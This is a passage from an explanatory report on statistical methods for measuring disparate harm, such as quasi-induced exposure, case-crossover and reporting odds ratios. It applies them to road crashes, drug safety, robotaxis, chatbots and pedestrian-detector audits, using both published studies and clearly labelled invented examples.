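The method also works for pedestrians. Onieva-García, Martínez-Ruiz and colleagues (2016), in *Gender and age differences in components of traffic-related pedestrian death rates*, analysed Spanish police records of 220,665 pedestrians involved in crashes between 1993 and 2011. In 39,743 cases, the driver had committed an infraction and the pedestrian had not. They treated these blameless pedestrians as a sample of everyone who was crossing or walking along a road. With population figures, this allowed them to split each group's death rate into three parts:

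deaths per resident = exposure per resident × collisions per unit of exposure × deaths per collision

The table gives some of their results as ratios to the figures for children up to 14.

| Age | Exposure | Crash risk | Fatality | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 2.93 | 2.03 |
| 45–54 | 1.41 | 0.56 | 3.76 | 2.97 |
| 65–74 | 2.83 | 0.51 | 4.62 | 6.68 |
| 75–84 | 4.10 | 0.49 | 5.74 | 11.49 |
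| 85–94 | 3.78 | 0.49 | 7.02 | 13.01 |

People aged 75 to 84 died at about 11.5 times the rate of children (4.10 × 0.49 × 5.74). They were exposed about four times as much, they had about half as many collisions for the same exposure, and a collision was nearly six times as likely to kill them. Judging by the death rate alone, someone might wrongly conclude that older people are bad at crossing roads. Onieva-García and colleagues therefore recommend longer crossing times at traffic lights for older pedestrians, and road safety education for children.

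The crash risk of 0.49 comes from just four counts. The register contains 25,609 pedestrians aged 75 to 84 and 34,575 children, a ratio of 0.74. Among the blameless pedestrians there were 5,841 and 3,850, a ratio of 1.52. Dividing 0.74 by 1.52 gives 0.49, and the population figures aren't needed. (The first pair of counts covers all pedestrians in crashes, whoever was at fault. Using only the pedestrians who had committed an infraction, as in the involvement ratio, would give 0.37.)

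Police in some provinces didn't record infractions, so fault is known for only about half of the pedestrians. If those provinces had unusually old or young populations, the two pairs of counts wouldn't be comparable. But limiting both pairs to pedestrians with known fault gives 0.50, so the missing data hardly matters here.

"Exposure" in this study is closer to time spent in the road than to distance walked. Older people cross more slowly, which probably explains part of the 4.10 figure. If an 80-year-old took one and a half times as long to cross as a child, the crash risk per crossing would be 0.74 times the child's instead of 0.49 times.

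The split is just as useful for comparing men and women. Spanish men aged 35 to 44 died as pedestrians four times as often as women of that age, even though their exposure was 18% lower. They had 45% more collisions for the same exposure, but most of the difference arose because they were 3.4 times as likely to die when they were in a collision. Onieva-García and colleagues suggest that men may have more severe collisions, for instance because they walk more at night.

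### Do blameless drivers represent everyone on the road?

Jiang tested the method against several other measures of traffic and got mixed results. The age and sex of blameless drivers in Michigan, Utah and California did not match mileage estimates based on a national travel survey. In Michigan, roadside observers recording seat-belt use had also noted each driver's sex and approximate age. The proportions of men and women they recorded matched the crash data statewide, but the age groups did not. On Interstate 94, where trucks were especially common, the crash data also did not match automatic counts of vehicle types.

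Jiang mostly blamed the comparison data, because the mileage estimates relied on census figures and it is hard to guess a driver's age from the roadside. Jiang may be right, but then these comparisons did little to validate the method for age, the characteristic that safety researchers most often want to study. In an earlier Kentucky study that Jiang reviews, the exposure of drivers over 64 estimated from trip diaries was two to three times the estimate from crash records.

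Crashes involving three or more vehicles offer another way to check whether skill at avoiding crashes distorts the sample. The first blameless driver may have had a chance to swerve, but later ones probably had less warning, so they should be a more random sample. If the two groups look alike, the distortion is probably small. Jiang compared blameless drivers in two-vehicle crashes with those in larger ones in California, Maine, Michigan and Utah, and found differences of no more than about 3 percentage points by sex, age group or vehicle type.

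That is reassuring only for large groups. In Michigan, drivers aged 80 and over made up 0.7% of the blameless drivers in two-vehicle crashes and 1.0% in crashes involving more vehicles. The gap is only 0.3 percentage points, but it would change the group's involvement ratio by about 30%. To support estimates for wheelchair users, a validation study would have to report relative differences.

*Validation of not-at-fault driver representativeness assumption for quasi-induced exposure* (2019) provides the best evidence that not-at-fault drivers represent drivers on the road. It compared drivers in the federal register of fatal crashes with drivers observed in a national roadside survey. In crashes of three or more vehicles, the not-at-fault drivers after the first did not differ significantly from the observed drivers in sex, vehicle type, time or type of road, and their ages were close enough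 for practical purposes. Most studies, however, use not-at-fault drivers from two-vehicle crashes, so they still depend on those drivers being similar to the ones after the first in larger crashes.

Quasi-induced exposure may also be poorly suited to measuring a risk factor's overall effect. In *Limits of the quasi-induced exposure method when compared with the standard case-control*, Lenguerrand, Martin and colleagues (2008) applied both methods to 10,748 drivers in France who had taken compulsory alcohol and cannabis tests after fatal crashes. Both methods found that alcohol and cannabis raised the risk of causing a fatal crash, but they weren't equivalent, mainly because they selected different drivers. The standard case-control design compares all drivers responsible for a crash with all those who weren't, across all crash types. Quasi-induced exposure studies two-vehicle and single-vehicle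 crashes separately, and a single-vehicle crash, such as a drunk driver hitting a tree, has no non-responsible driver for comparison. Lenguerrand and colleagues prefer the standard design for judging a risk factor's overall effect on road safety.

### Teenagers who drive without a licence

Researchers can also use blameless drivers to measure exposure itself. *Sex Differences in the Amount and Patterns of Car-Driving Exposure in Spain* (Mateos-Granados, Martín-delosReyes et al., 2021) compared the blameless drivers in crash records with the register of licence holders. More women than men held licences, but the crash records contained 19,145 blameless women and 32,684 blameless men. The odds ratio was 0.50, which suggests that a woman with a licence drove about half as much as a man with one. Between midnight and 6 a.m. the ratio was 0.35.

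This method is most useful for a group that no register lists and whose members have reason to lie in surveys. In *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina*, Wang, Foss and Goodwin (2022) estimated how much of the driving by 16- and 17-year-olds was done by teenagers who had never had a licence. They took 90,467 two-vehicle crashes from 1991 to 2016 in which the blameless driver was 16 or 17, and looked up each blameless driver in the state's licensing records. On average, 1.2% of the 16-year-olds and 1.7% of the 17-year-olds had never been licensed. In a closer analysis of the ten years around a change in the licensing rules, the figure was 3.3% for Black teenagers and 2.9% for those in the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods.

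Surveys had suggested that unlicensed driving was more common. In a national survey of American students, 4% said they drove without a licence for at least an hour a week. But that is a share of students, while the North Carolina figures are shares of driving, so both could be right if unlicensed teenagers drive less than licensed ones.

Wang and colleagues note that their figures could be too low because unlicensed drivers may be more likely to leave the scene and police may be more inclined to blame them. If half of the blameless unlicensed drivers were missing from the data for these reasons, the true unlicensed share at age 17 would be about 3.3% instead of 1.7%. The researchers checked for racial bias and found none, since police noted no contributing action by 32.1% of the white teenagers in crashes and 31.8% of the Black teenagers. They had no similar check for bias against unlicensed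 drivers.

### Where the method goes wrong

A few errors in assigning fault can distort the odds ratio a lot, because each one moves a driver from the bottom of the ratio to the top, or the reverse. In the constructed example, if police wrongly blamed the older driver in 6 of the 30 crashes that someone else had caused, the odds ratio would rise from 2.1 to 3.0, although only 6 of 500 crashes had changed. Random errors instead pull the odds ratio toward 1. If police reversed fault in a random tenth of all the crashes, it would fall to 1.8.

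Errors in assigning fault are likely to be biased. Jiang cites research on a "negative halo effect", in which police blame drivers who have been drinking or whose licence is suspended, regardless of how they drove. Officers are also unlikely to issue a citation to someone who has died. Many researchers therefore look at what each driver did (such as failing to yield) instead of who got a ticket, but the same officer usually records both.

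Estimated exposure also depends on which driving errors the analyst uses. Zhang, Cai and Li (2023), in *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions*, sorted 114,666 Michigan crashes by the at-fault driver's error. Drivers over 60 made up 18.7% of the blameless parties when the other driver had ignored a signal or sign, but 13.5% when the other driver had turned improperly, so the choice of error could change their estimated exposure by more than a third. Men made up 62% of those hit by speeding drivers and 50% of those hit by drivers who failed to stop in time. Different errors probably happen in different places and at different hours, so the blameless parties come from different traffic.

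Some groups are also better than others at avoiding other people's errors. If cautious drivers avoid 30% of the collisions that an average driver would have been hit in, their exposure will look 30% too low and their involvement ratio 43% too high. Speed differences can also distort estimates of exposure. Jiang argues that cars on motorways overtake trucks far more often than trucks overtake cars, so trucks get hit more often than their share of the traffic would imply. In the Michigan data, the involvement ratio of heavy vehicles fell from 1.17 on roads with limits below 40 mph to 0.82 on those above 55 mph, though the different mix of traffic on faster roads could explain part of that fall.

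#### Frail people in injury registers

The Spanish register covers only crashes that injured or killed someone. A slow collision might leave a child unhurt but break an 80-year-old's hip, and only the older person would enter the register. Onieva-García and colleagues acknowledge that older people are therefore overrepresented among the blameless pedestrians, which makes their exposure look higher than it is.

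Dividing a complete count of collisions by this inflated exposure would understate older people's crash risk. In the Spanish study, both counts come from the same register, so most of the inflation should cancel, and the error appears in the fatality ratio instead. Suppose the register was 1.5 times as likely to include a collision involving someone aged 75 to 84 as one involving a child. Correcting for that difference would lower the exposure ratio from 4.10 to 2.7 and raise the fatality ratio from 5.74 to 8.6. The crash risk would stay at 0.49 and the death rate at 11.5.

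The error would not cancel out for robotaxis if the two counts came from different sources. American operators' crash reports include pedestrians who were struck but not injured. Comparing those reports with a police register of injuries would overstate wheelchair users' exposure and understate the danger robotaxis pose to them.

### Control events for AI products

A blameless driver's crash is one example of a control event, a recorded event that occurs in proportion to exposure and doesn't depend on the risk being studied. To find one for an AI product, an analyst would have to check four conditions:

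1. The event happens to every group equally often per unit of exposure.
2. The flaw under study doesn't make the event more or less likely.
3. The event comes from the same places, times and kinds of use as the harm.
4. Any gaps in recording or labelling a group are the same for the event as for the harm, so that they cancel.

Hard braking for pedestrians, for instance, would be a poor control event for robotaxis. A car that fails to recognise a wheelchair won't brake for it, so the group in most danger would appear to have little exposure.

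The following two candidates are illustrations with invented numbers, not published applications.

#### Robotaxis: pedestrians hit by careless human drivers

Suppose that at-fault human drivers in a city injured 200 blameless pedestrians, 4 of them in wheelchairs, and that robotaxis injured 50 pedestrians, 3 of them in wheelchairs. The odds ratio is (3 × 196) ÷ (47 × 4) = 3.1, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 14.5. Because the interval includes 1, even 50 robotaxi injuries, far more than the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's data, would not show whether robotaxis injure wheelchair users disproportionately.

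A robotaxi's failure to recognise wheelchairs has no effect on human drivers, and the analyst can limit both counts to the same streets and hours. But the method assumes that human drivers hit everyone equally often per encounter, which may not be true. Someone in a wheelchair sits lower, so a driver may notice them later, and they can't jump aside. If careless drivers injured wheelchair users twice as often per encounter as other pedestrians, the control events would double the group's apparent exposure, and the true rate ratio for robotaxis would be 6.3.

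The uncorrected 3.1 would still mean that the gap in danger between wheelchair users and other pedestrians was 3.1 times as wide with robotaxis as with careless human drivers. A city deciding whether to replace some of its human drivers with robotaxis may care more about that comparison than about the 6.3.

Incomplete labelling could badly distort the estimate. If police coded only about 35% of wheelchairs, as Kraemer and Benton's data suggest, the 4 coded cases would represent about 11. If an analyst had found every wheelchair in the robotaxi crashes by reading the narratives, correcting for the police undercount would reduce the odds ratio from 3.1 to 1.1, almost eliminating the disparity.

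#### Chatbots: users cut off by an outage

A server failure interrupts whoever is using a chatbot at the time, regardless of what they are talking about or how well the chatbot handles a crisis. The interrupted users are therefore a fair sample of the people online at that moment. One failure on a school morning would miss most teenagers, so the analyst would need several failures at different hours.

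Most of the interrupted conversations would still be about homework or recipes, while the harm arises in conversations about suicidal thoughts. If teenagers raise that subject more often than adults, they could suffer more harm per hour of use even if the chatbot answered both groups equally well. The company could narrow the sample to conversations its classifier flags, but then it might as well draw a random sample from its logs without waiting for an outage.

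Outsiders would have to rely on complaints. Suppose they collect 5,000 complaints about outages, 400 of them from teenagers, and 150 reports of harmful replies, 30 of them from teenagers. The odds ratio for harm, comparing teenagers with adults, is 2.9. If teenagers are only half as likely as adults to complain about an outage, the corrected ratio is 1.4. If they are also half as likely to report harm, it returns to 2.9. There is no obvious reason for teenagers to underreport both to the same degree, since they would complain about an outage themselves, whereas a harmful conversation may come to light only when a parent finds it.

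## Comparing cases with themselves and with other reports

Control events such as chatbot outages are useful only if somebody has recorded them, and often the only records are of people who came to harm. Three study designs can still make comparisons using those records. One compares each person with themselves at an earlier time, another compares two people in the same crash, and a third, from drug safety, compares reports of one harm with reports of other problems. These designs don't need a denominator, but they can't give a group's absolute harm rate.

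### Phone calls in the ten minutes before a crash

The case-crossover design checks whether a suspected trigger was more common just before the harm than at an earlier, uneventful time. Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997), in *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions*, applied it to 699 Toronto drivers who owned mobile phones and had been in a collision that caused substantial damage but no injuries. They used billing records to look for calls in the ten minutes before each collision and in the same ten minutes of the previous day.

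They found that 170 drivers had used the phone just before the collision, 37 had used it the day before, and 13 had done both. So 157 had used it only before the collision and 24 only the day before. The other drivers drop out, because someone who phoned in both periods or in neither gives no hint of whether phoning matters. If calls had no effect, the two remaining counts should be about equal. Their ratio estimates how much the trigger multiplies the risk:

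rate ratio = trigger only before the harm ÷ trigger only at the earlier time = 157 ÷ 24 ≈ 6.5

This is too high if some people weren't driving at that hour the day before, since their phone use then doesn't show how often they call while driving. In a pilot survey, 35% of drivers had not been on the road, so Redelmeier and Tibshirani divided the ratio by 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.65), which gave 4.3 (95% interval 3.0 to 6.5). Among the 72 drivers who were confident that they had driven in both periods, the ratio was 7.0, so the correction may have been too strong. Redelmeier and Tibshirani later argued in a reply to critics, *Car phones and car crashes*, that they had underestimated the risk.

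Each driver serves as his or her own comparison, so traits that stay the same from day to day, such as age, eyesight and temperament, cannot distort the result. Factors that change still can. Redelmeier and Tibshirani give the example of emotional stress, which might make someone phone more and also drive worse. The timing of the calls is some evidence against this explanation. The ratio was 4.8 for calls within five minutes of the collision but only 1.3 for calls more than fifteen minutes before it, and stress would probably last longer than fifteen minutes.

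### Chat logs and bad days

Chat logs contain far more detail than phone bills, and researchers don't always need a company's help to get them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed logs volunteered by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots.

Suppose researchers obtained logs from 200 teenagers who had harmed themselves. Suppose also that 60 of them had a long chatbot conversation in the 24 hours before the harm but not in the same 24 hours a week earlier, and that 20 had one only in the earlier period. The ratio of the first count to the second would be 3, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 5.0.

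But distress could produce that ratio even if the chatbot had no effect. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a survey in which 3 in 10 adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health, and people presumably do so most when they feel worst. Suppose chatbots have no effect on self-harm, teenagers have long conversations with them on 60% of bad days and 20% of ordinary days, and self-harm happens only on bad days. If the comparison day is an ordinary one, 48% of the teenagers (0.6 × 0.8) will have had a long conversation only before the harm, and 8% (0.4 × 0.2) only on the comparison day a week earlier. Dividing 48% by 8% would make long conversations appear to multiply the risk of self-harm by six.

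Researchers could correct for this by picking a comparison day on which the teenager was equally distressed, but they would need a record of distress separate from the chatbot logs, such as a diary or messages to friends. The logs reveal distress only when the teenager used the chatbot, so every comparison day picked from them would include chatbot use, and the ratio would come out too low.

They could also compare the chatbot's replies instead of use, by checking whether it encouraged self-harm more often in the last distressed conversation before the harm than in the same teenager's earlier distressed conversations. This is closer to something the company can fix. The comparison could still be biased, because deeper distress may provoke worse replies.

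Some harms have no clear starting point. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) describes 185 reports, but only 86 included even the month when the harm began. If a delusion grows over several weeks, there is no short period just before it to examine, as there is with the ten minutes before a crash.

A related design, the self-controlled case series, uses each person's whole observed time instead of a single comparison day. Suppose 50 people each had one crisis in a year, each used a companion chatbot on 73 of the 365 days, and 20 of the crises fell on those days. Then

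rate ratio = (20 ÷ 73) ÷ (30 ÷ 292) ≈ 2.7

In its standard form, this design assumes that the harm doesn't affect later use. If parents take away a teenager's phone after a suicide attempt, the data then include months without a chatbot and probably without another attempt, which makes the chatbot look more dangerous than it is. Growing chatbot use creates a similar bias in both designs if the comparison period is far in the past. *The Symmetric Pair Matching Design* (2026) proposes a self-controlled method that adjusts for such time effects automatically.

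#### Why the ratio is not a group's harm rate

Even a perfect case-crossover study of teenagers would leave their harm rate unknown, as these invented figures show.

| | Teenagers | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Crises per million hours without the chatbot | 6 | 1 |
| Crises per million hours with the chatbot | 18 | 3 |
| Case-crossover ratio | 3 | 3 |
| Extra crises per million hours of use | 12 | 2 |

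An hour of use causes six times as much harm among teenagers, but the ratio is the same for both groups. The ratio could even be lower for the group in greater danger if its members were already at high risk without the chatbot.

Redelmeier and Tibshirani compared age groups and found a ratio of 6.5 for drivers under 25 and 3.3 for those aged 55 and over. The trend was not statistically significant, and with only 21 and 10 phone users in those groups, neither interval had an upper limit. If the difference is real, calls multiply risk more for young drivers than for older ones, but this would not show how many crashes young drivers have per call.

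The design is more useful for estimating the numerator. If the ratio of 4.3 is causal, calls caused about 77% (3.3 ÷ 4.3) of the 170 collisions that followed a call, or roughly 130 of the 699. A similar calculation for teenagers could separate crises that a chatbot caused from those that merely followed its use, which was not possible with the Danish psychiatric notes. The analyst would still have to divide by exposure to get a rate.

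### Two people in the same car

The Spanish pedestrian study could separate frailty from crash risk because its register included crashes in which nobody died. That is harder with a register of only fatal crashes. Evans (2004), in *Gender, age, and alcohol effects on survival*, points out that when a driver is alone and no other vehicle is involved, the crash appears in the American register only if the driver died, so the death rate in the register is 100% for both women and men.

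Evans's solution, double-pair comparison, uses cars with two occupants, at least one of whom died. To compare female and male drivers, the analyst takes one set of crashes in which a woman was driving a male passenger and another in which a man was driving a similar male passenger, then calculates

*r*₁ = deaths of female drivers ÷ deaths of their passengers

*r*₂ = deaths of male drivers ÷ deaths of their passengers

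*R* = *r*₁ ÷ *r*₂

Because the driver and passenger were in the same crash, the number of crashes cancels within each ratio, and their severity approximately cancels too. Dividing one ratio by the other removes the difference between the two seats and the frailty of the passengers, leaving a woman's risk of dying relative to a man's in a similar crash.

For unbelted drivers of about 40 with male passengers aged 16 to 24, Evans counted 90 driver deaths and 36 passenger deaths when the driver was a woman, and 244 driver deaths and 133 passenger deaths when the driver was a man. So *r*₁ is 2.50, *r*₂ is 1.83 and *R* is 1.36. A rough 95% interval for this comparison runs from 0.9 to 2.1, so Evans repeated it with seven other kinds of passenger. The combined estimate was that women of about 40 were 20% more likely to die than men of that age, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. Between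 the ages of 20 and 35, the figure was 28%, with a standard error of 3 points.

An analyst who knows the difference in frailty can better estimate from the death counts who crashes. In 2001, 3.4 times as many male as female drivers aged 20 died on American roads. Since a young woman was 28% more likely to die in a given crash, Evans multiplied 3.4 by 1.28 and concluded that young men were 4.4 times as likely to be in a potentially lethal crash.

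The results can contradict common assumptions about who is fragile. *Adults and children in severe motor vehicle crashes* matched adults with children from the same crashes and found that the adults were at higher risk (odds ratio 2.6, adjusted for seat belts and seating position).

A robotaxi study could pair each passenger who uses a wheelchair with a companion in the same car, and do the same for other passengers. The result would reflect both the person's frailty and how well the car secures the wheelchair. The companions in the two sets would have to be alike. If wheelchair users often travel with elderly spouses who are easily hurt, *r*₁ would be too low and the study would understate wheelchair users' risk. Evans deals with this by matching passengers on age, sex and seat belt use.

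The small number of cases is a bigger obstacle. Even 90 and 36 deaths left a wide interval, and robotaxis have hurt few passengers. The method also can't show whether the cars fail to detect wheelchairs in the street, because it starts from crashes that have happened. It has no obvious use for chatbots, because their conversations rarely include a second person.

### Reporting ratios from drug safety

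Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects but often don't know how many people took the drug, so they compare reports about that drug with reports about others. In a made-up example, 10% of the reports about one drug concern liver damage, compared with 2% for other drugs, so the drug deserves a closer look. An analyst can study a vulnerable group of chatbot users in the same way, by comparing the share of the group's reports that concern a particular harm with the share among other users' reports.

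| | Self-harm reports | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 20 (*a*) | 180 (*b*) |
| Everyone else | 100 (*c*) | 3,900 (*d*) |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe the two most common measures:

reporting odds ratio = (*a* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *c*) = (20 × 3,900) ÷ (180 × 100) ≈ 4.3

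proportional reporting ratio = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)] = 10% ÷ 2.5% = 4.0

The odds ratio has a 95% interval from 2.6 to 7.2, calculated with the same formula as the odds ratios for blameless drivers. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) favours the odds ratio because it fits the logic of a case-control study. The self-harm reports are the cases, and the other complaints are a proxy for exposure, as control events are.

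Writing each count as exposure × rate × recording probability shows what the odds ratio contains:

reporting odds ratio = (rate ratio for self-harm ÷ rate ratio for other problems) × (recording ratio for self-harm ÷ recording ratio for other problems)

Each ratio compares teenagers with everyone else. Exposure has cancelled, so the result doesn't depend on how many teenagers use the chatbot. But it equals the rate ratio for self-harm only if the other three ratios multiply to 1.

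Teenagers and their parents might well report serious harm but not lesser problems. A parent may report a suicide attempt, for example, while nobody reports a wrong answer about homework. If they file only half of teenagers' other complaints, and everything else in the table is complete, full reporting would raise the 180 to 360 and halve the odds ratio from 4.3 to 2.2.

Comparing reports with other reports can miss a chatbot that treats a group badly in every respect. If teenagers suffered every kind of problem three times as often as adults, and both groups were equally likely to report them, the odds ratio for self-harm would be 1.

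#### What drug reports reveal about men and women

Sex differences in drug reports show how much exposure and reporting habits can affect report counts. *Adverse Drug Events by Sex After Adjusting for Baseline Rates* analysed 19.9 million reports to the FDA, the American drug regulator. Before adjustment for drug use, the median number of reports was 45% higher for women than for men. After adjustment, the excess was 15%, and its uncertainty interval included zero.

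A reporting ratio avoids that exposure problem but is still affected by differences in reporting habits. According to *Sex and gender differences and pharmacovigilance*, women accounted for 60% of the reports in the World Health Organization's global database, but a larger share of men's reports were serious or fatal. A reporting odds ratio for fatal reactions would therefore make men look more at risk. They may be, or they may just be less likely to report minor reactions such as rashes.

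*Gender differences in spontaneous adverse event reports associated with zolpidem*, a South Korean study of a sleeping pill, describes its odds ratios as independent of the amount of drug use and of each gender's reporting behaviour. It is right about drug use, but the claim about reporting behaviour holds only if each gender's reporting habits affect all the reports in the comparison equally.

Comparison with other products can help remove the effect of a group's reporting habits. Suppose that the odds ratio for self-harm reports, comparing teenagers with everyone else, is 4.3 for one chatbot and 2.0 for a set of other apps. If teenagers are equally reluctant to report minor problems with all of these products, that reluctance cancels when the analyst divides 4.3 by 2.0. The result, 2.2, measures how much more strongly self-harm reports are associated with teenagers for the chatbot than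 for the other apps. This ratio would miss a danger that all the products share.

Analysts can also check a reporting ratio by calculating it for a harm that the product shouldn't affect. *Disproportionate reporting of euglycaemic and diabetic ketoacidosis with SGLT-2 inhibitors* did this for a class of diabetes drugs, using fractures and road accidents. In the American data, the odds ratio for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, was 67, while those for fractures and road accidents were 0.66 and 0.75. The last two should have been near 1 but were reliably below it, so a ratio of 0.7 or 1.4 in such data may mean very little. For a chatbot, reports of the app freezing might serve as the unrelated problem.

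#### When is a ratio worth investigating?

Analysts commonly treat a reporting odds ratio as a signal if the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds 1 and there are at least three reports, though some require five. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) instead required more than 100 reports of muscle breakdown for a drug. That threshold is reasonable in a database with millions of reports, but it would rule out nearly any small group of AI users.

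The looser rule produces false alarms when analysts screen many combinations, a risk that *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) also mentions. With 20 groups and 50 kinds of complaint, about 25 of the 1,000 ratios would pass the interval test by chance.

Cutroneo and colleagues regard these ratios as a first screen, after which someone has to read the individual reports. They stress that the ratios can't be used to estimate risk, and complain that many published studies use them to claim causation or to rank drugs by safety. Likewise, the 4.3 in the example would justify a closer look at the 20 teenagers' cases, but not a claim of quadrupled risk.

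### Evidence from AI systems

No published study appears to have used a case-crossover design, double-pair comparison or reporting ratio to measure how an AI system harms a particular group, but some recent work contains what such a study would need.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) examined 71 news articles about 36 cases. Where age and severity were known, 19 of 21 articles about minors and 17 of 35 about adults described a death. These counts give a reporting odds ratio of 10 but a proportional reporting ratio of only 1.9. The measures differ because deaths are so common in the articles. Since 49% of the adult articles described a death, the proportional ratio couldn't exceed 2.1 even if every article about a minor described one.

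Neither number measures the danger to minors. News outlets are more likely to report a teenager's suicide than milder distress, and several may cover the same death. Lawsuits also draw attention to the worst cases, and 42 of the 45 articles with information on legal action mentioned a lawsuit. The review warns that its age patterns reflect media coverage rather than differences in risk.

Medical devices have a proper reporting system. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 reports to the FDA about devices that use AI. Of these, 91% are labelled in the FDA's database as malfunctions rather than injuries or deaths, compared with 77% of reports about other devices, a reporting odds ratio of about 3.0. But 594 of the 943 reports concern just two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor.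 Malfunctions make up 99% of reports for the first and 84% for the second, so the malfunction share differs about as much between these two products as it does between AI devices and other devices.

The FDA's data would be hard to use for comparing groups of patients. All 943 reports lack the location of the event, and 73% don't indicate whether a health professional filed them. The labels can also be wrong, as two reports are labeled "death" but neither links the death to the device. Babic and colleagues also lacked figures on how much people use each device, and note that the two products may dominate the data simply because their makers report diligently.

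*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used FDA reports to study which of 903 AI devices were later recalled, but it compared devices rather than patients. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, found no single estimate of AI-related harm with a proper denominator.

#### A test that runs as reports arrive

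*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest method for finding harmed groups. The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users, instead of with other complaints. The test updates after every report and raises an alarm when the group is over-represented by more than a chosen factor, *β*. It accounts for the repeated checking and the number of groups, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed limit.

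Over-representation could simply mean that the group reports more readily. Dai and colleagues handle this by assuming a limit, *b*, on how many reports the group files per actual harm, relative to the average. Then

group's harm rate ÷ average harm rate ≥ *β* ÷ *b*

If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and it over-reports by at most 25%, its harm rate is at least 1.4 times the average.

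They tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With *β* set to 2, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, all by late March 2021. Flagging boys aged 12 to 17 took 241 to 530 reports, partly because 12- to 15-year-olds could not get the vaccine until May. They were using old data and already knew which side effect to look for. They also ran the test on mortgage decisions, where it also flagged groups known to face discrimination.

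The vaccine test relied on government figures for how many people of each age and sex had been vaccinated. For chatbots or robotaxis, the analyst would have to estimate the group's share of exposure from a survey or from control events, and any error in that estimate would distort the result. If teenagers made up 10% of users instead of an assumed 5%, their over-representation would be only half as large as it seemed. Dai and colleagues' test also tends to flag a small group later than a larger one that is over-represented by the same factor.

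## Testing the system directly on members of the group

A disparity audit can begin before the system is on the market, whereas Dai and colleagues' test can begin only after people have been harmed and reported it. The analyst assembles test cases for each group, runs the system on them and compares the error rates. The denominator is known because the analyst decides how many cases to include, and a group that accounts for 1% of real encounters can make up half of the test cases.

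But the result is an error rate per test case, and converting it to a harm rate per encounter requires information that the audit doesn't provide.

### How eight detectors came to miss 44% of children

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), later retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, audited eight pedestrian detectors, programs that look for people in camera images. The audit used 8,311 street images from four public datasets, whose annotators had drawn a box around each pedestrian but had not noted anyone's age. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians as children or adults, skipping anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, and a third settled their disagreements. The two labellers' agreement on age, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was between 0.83 and 0.93. The final set contained 591 children and 19,524 adults.

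Li and colleagues then ran each detector on the images. A detection counted if the detector's box and the annotators' box overlapped by more than half of the area they covered together. For each group,

miss rate = pedestrians missed ÷ (pedestrians missed + pedestrians detected)

The table shows four of the detectors and the average of all eight.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference (points) | Ratio |
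|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average of eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, so there is little doubt about the direction of the gap. Its size depends on how it is expressed. Replacing CSP with Faster R-CNN would nearly halve the share of children missed, but the ratio of the miss rate for children to that for adults would rise from 1.3 to 5.0. Someone who looked only at the ratio would think the change had made things worse for children.

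Li and colleagues also report that the gap widens at night, from 22.5 points to 25.5. This increase is much less certain, because their percentages imply that the night images contained only 71 children, so chance alone could move the children's miss rate by up to about 11 points in either direction. The ratio of children's to adults' miss rates fell at night, from 2.2 to 1.7. To test whether the imbalance between groups affected the overall result, the researchers discarded up to 80% of the adults. The gap barely changed, but this test doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few children.

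### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

The first version of the paper also reported that the detectors were 7.52 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned pedestrians. In later versions, the detectors missed lighter-skinned pedestrians more often by 0.44 points, with average miss rates of 30.2% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 29.7% for darker-skinned ones.

The reason for the change is unclear. A different way of averaging can't explain it, because no average of the eight gaps in the revised results could exceed the largest one, where a detector missed darker-skinned pedestrians 3.4 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned ones. Either the detectors' output or the scoring must have changed. The revision was also incomplete, since the introduction to one later version still lists skin tone among the significant biases.

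The original figure still circulates. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* gives it as "just over 7.5%" and attributes it to training images that show mostly light-skinned people. The images may well be skewed that way, but there is no longer an average gap to explain. OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, repeats the finding without a number and classes the study as an AI incident, although the researchers only ran software on photographs.

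### Newer audits, and the missing wheelchair users

As early as 2019, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* found that the methods of that time were clearly worse at detecting children. The eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested are research models from roughly 2015 to 2021, so a robotaxi company's own system could have a much smaller gap or, in principle, a larger one.

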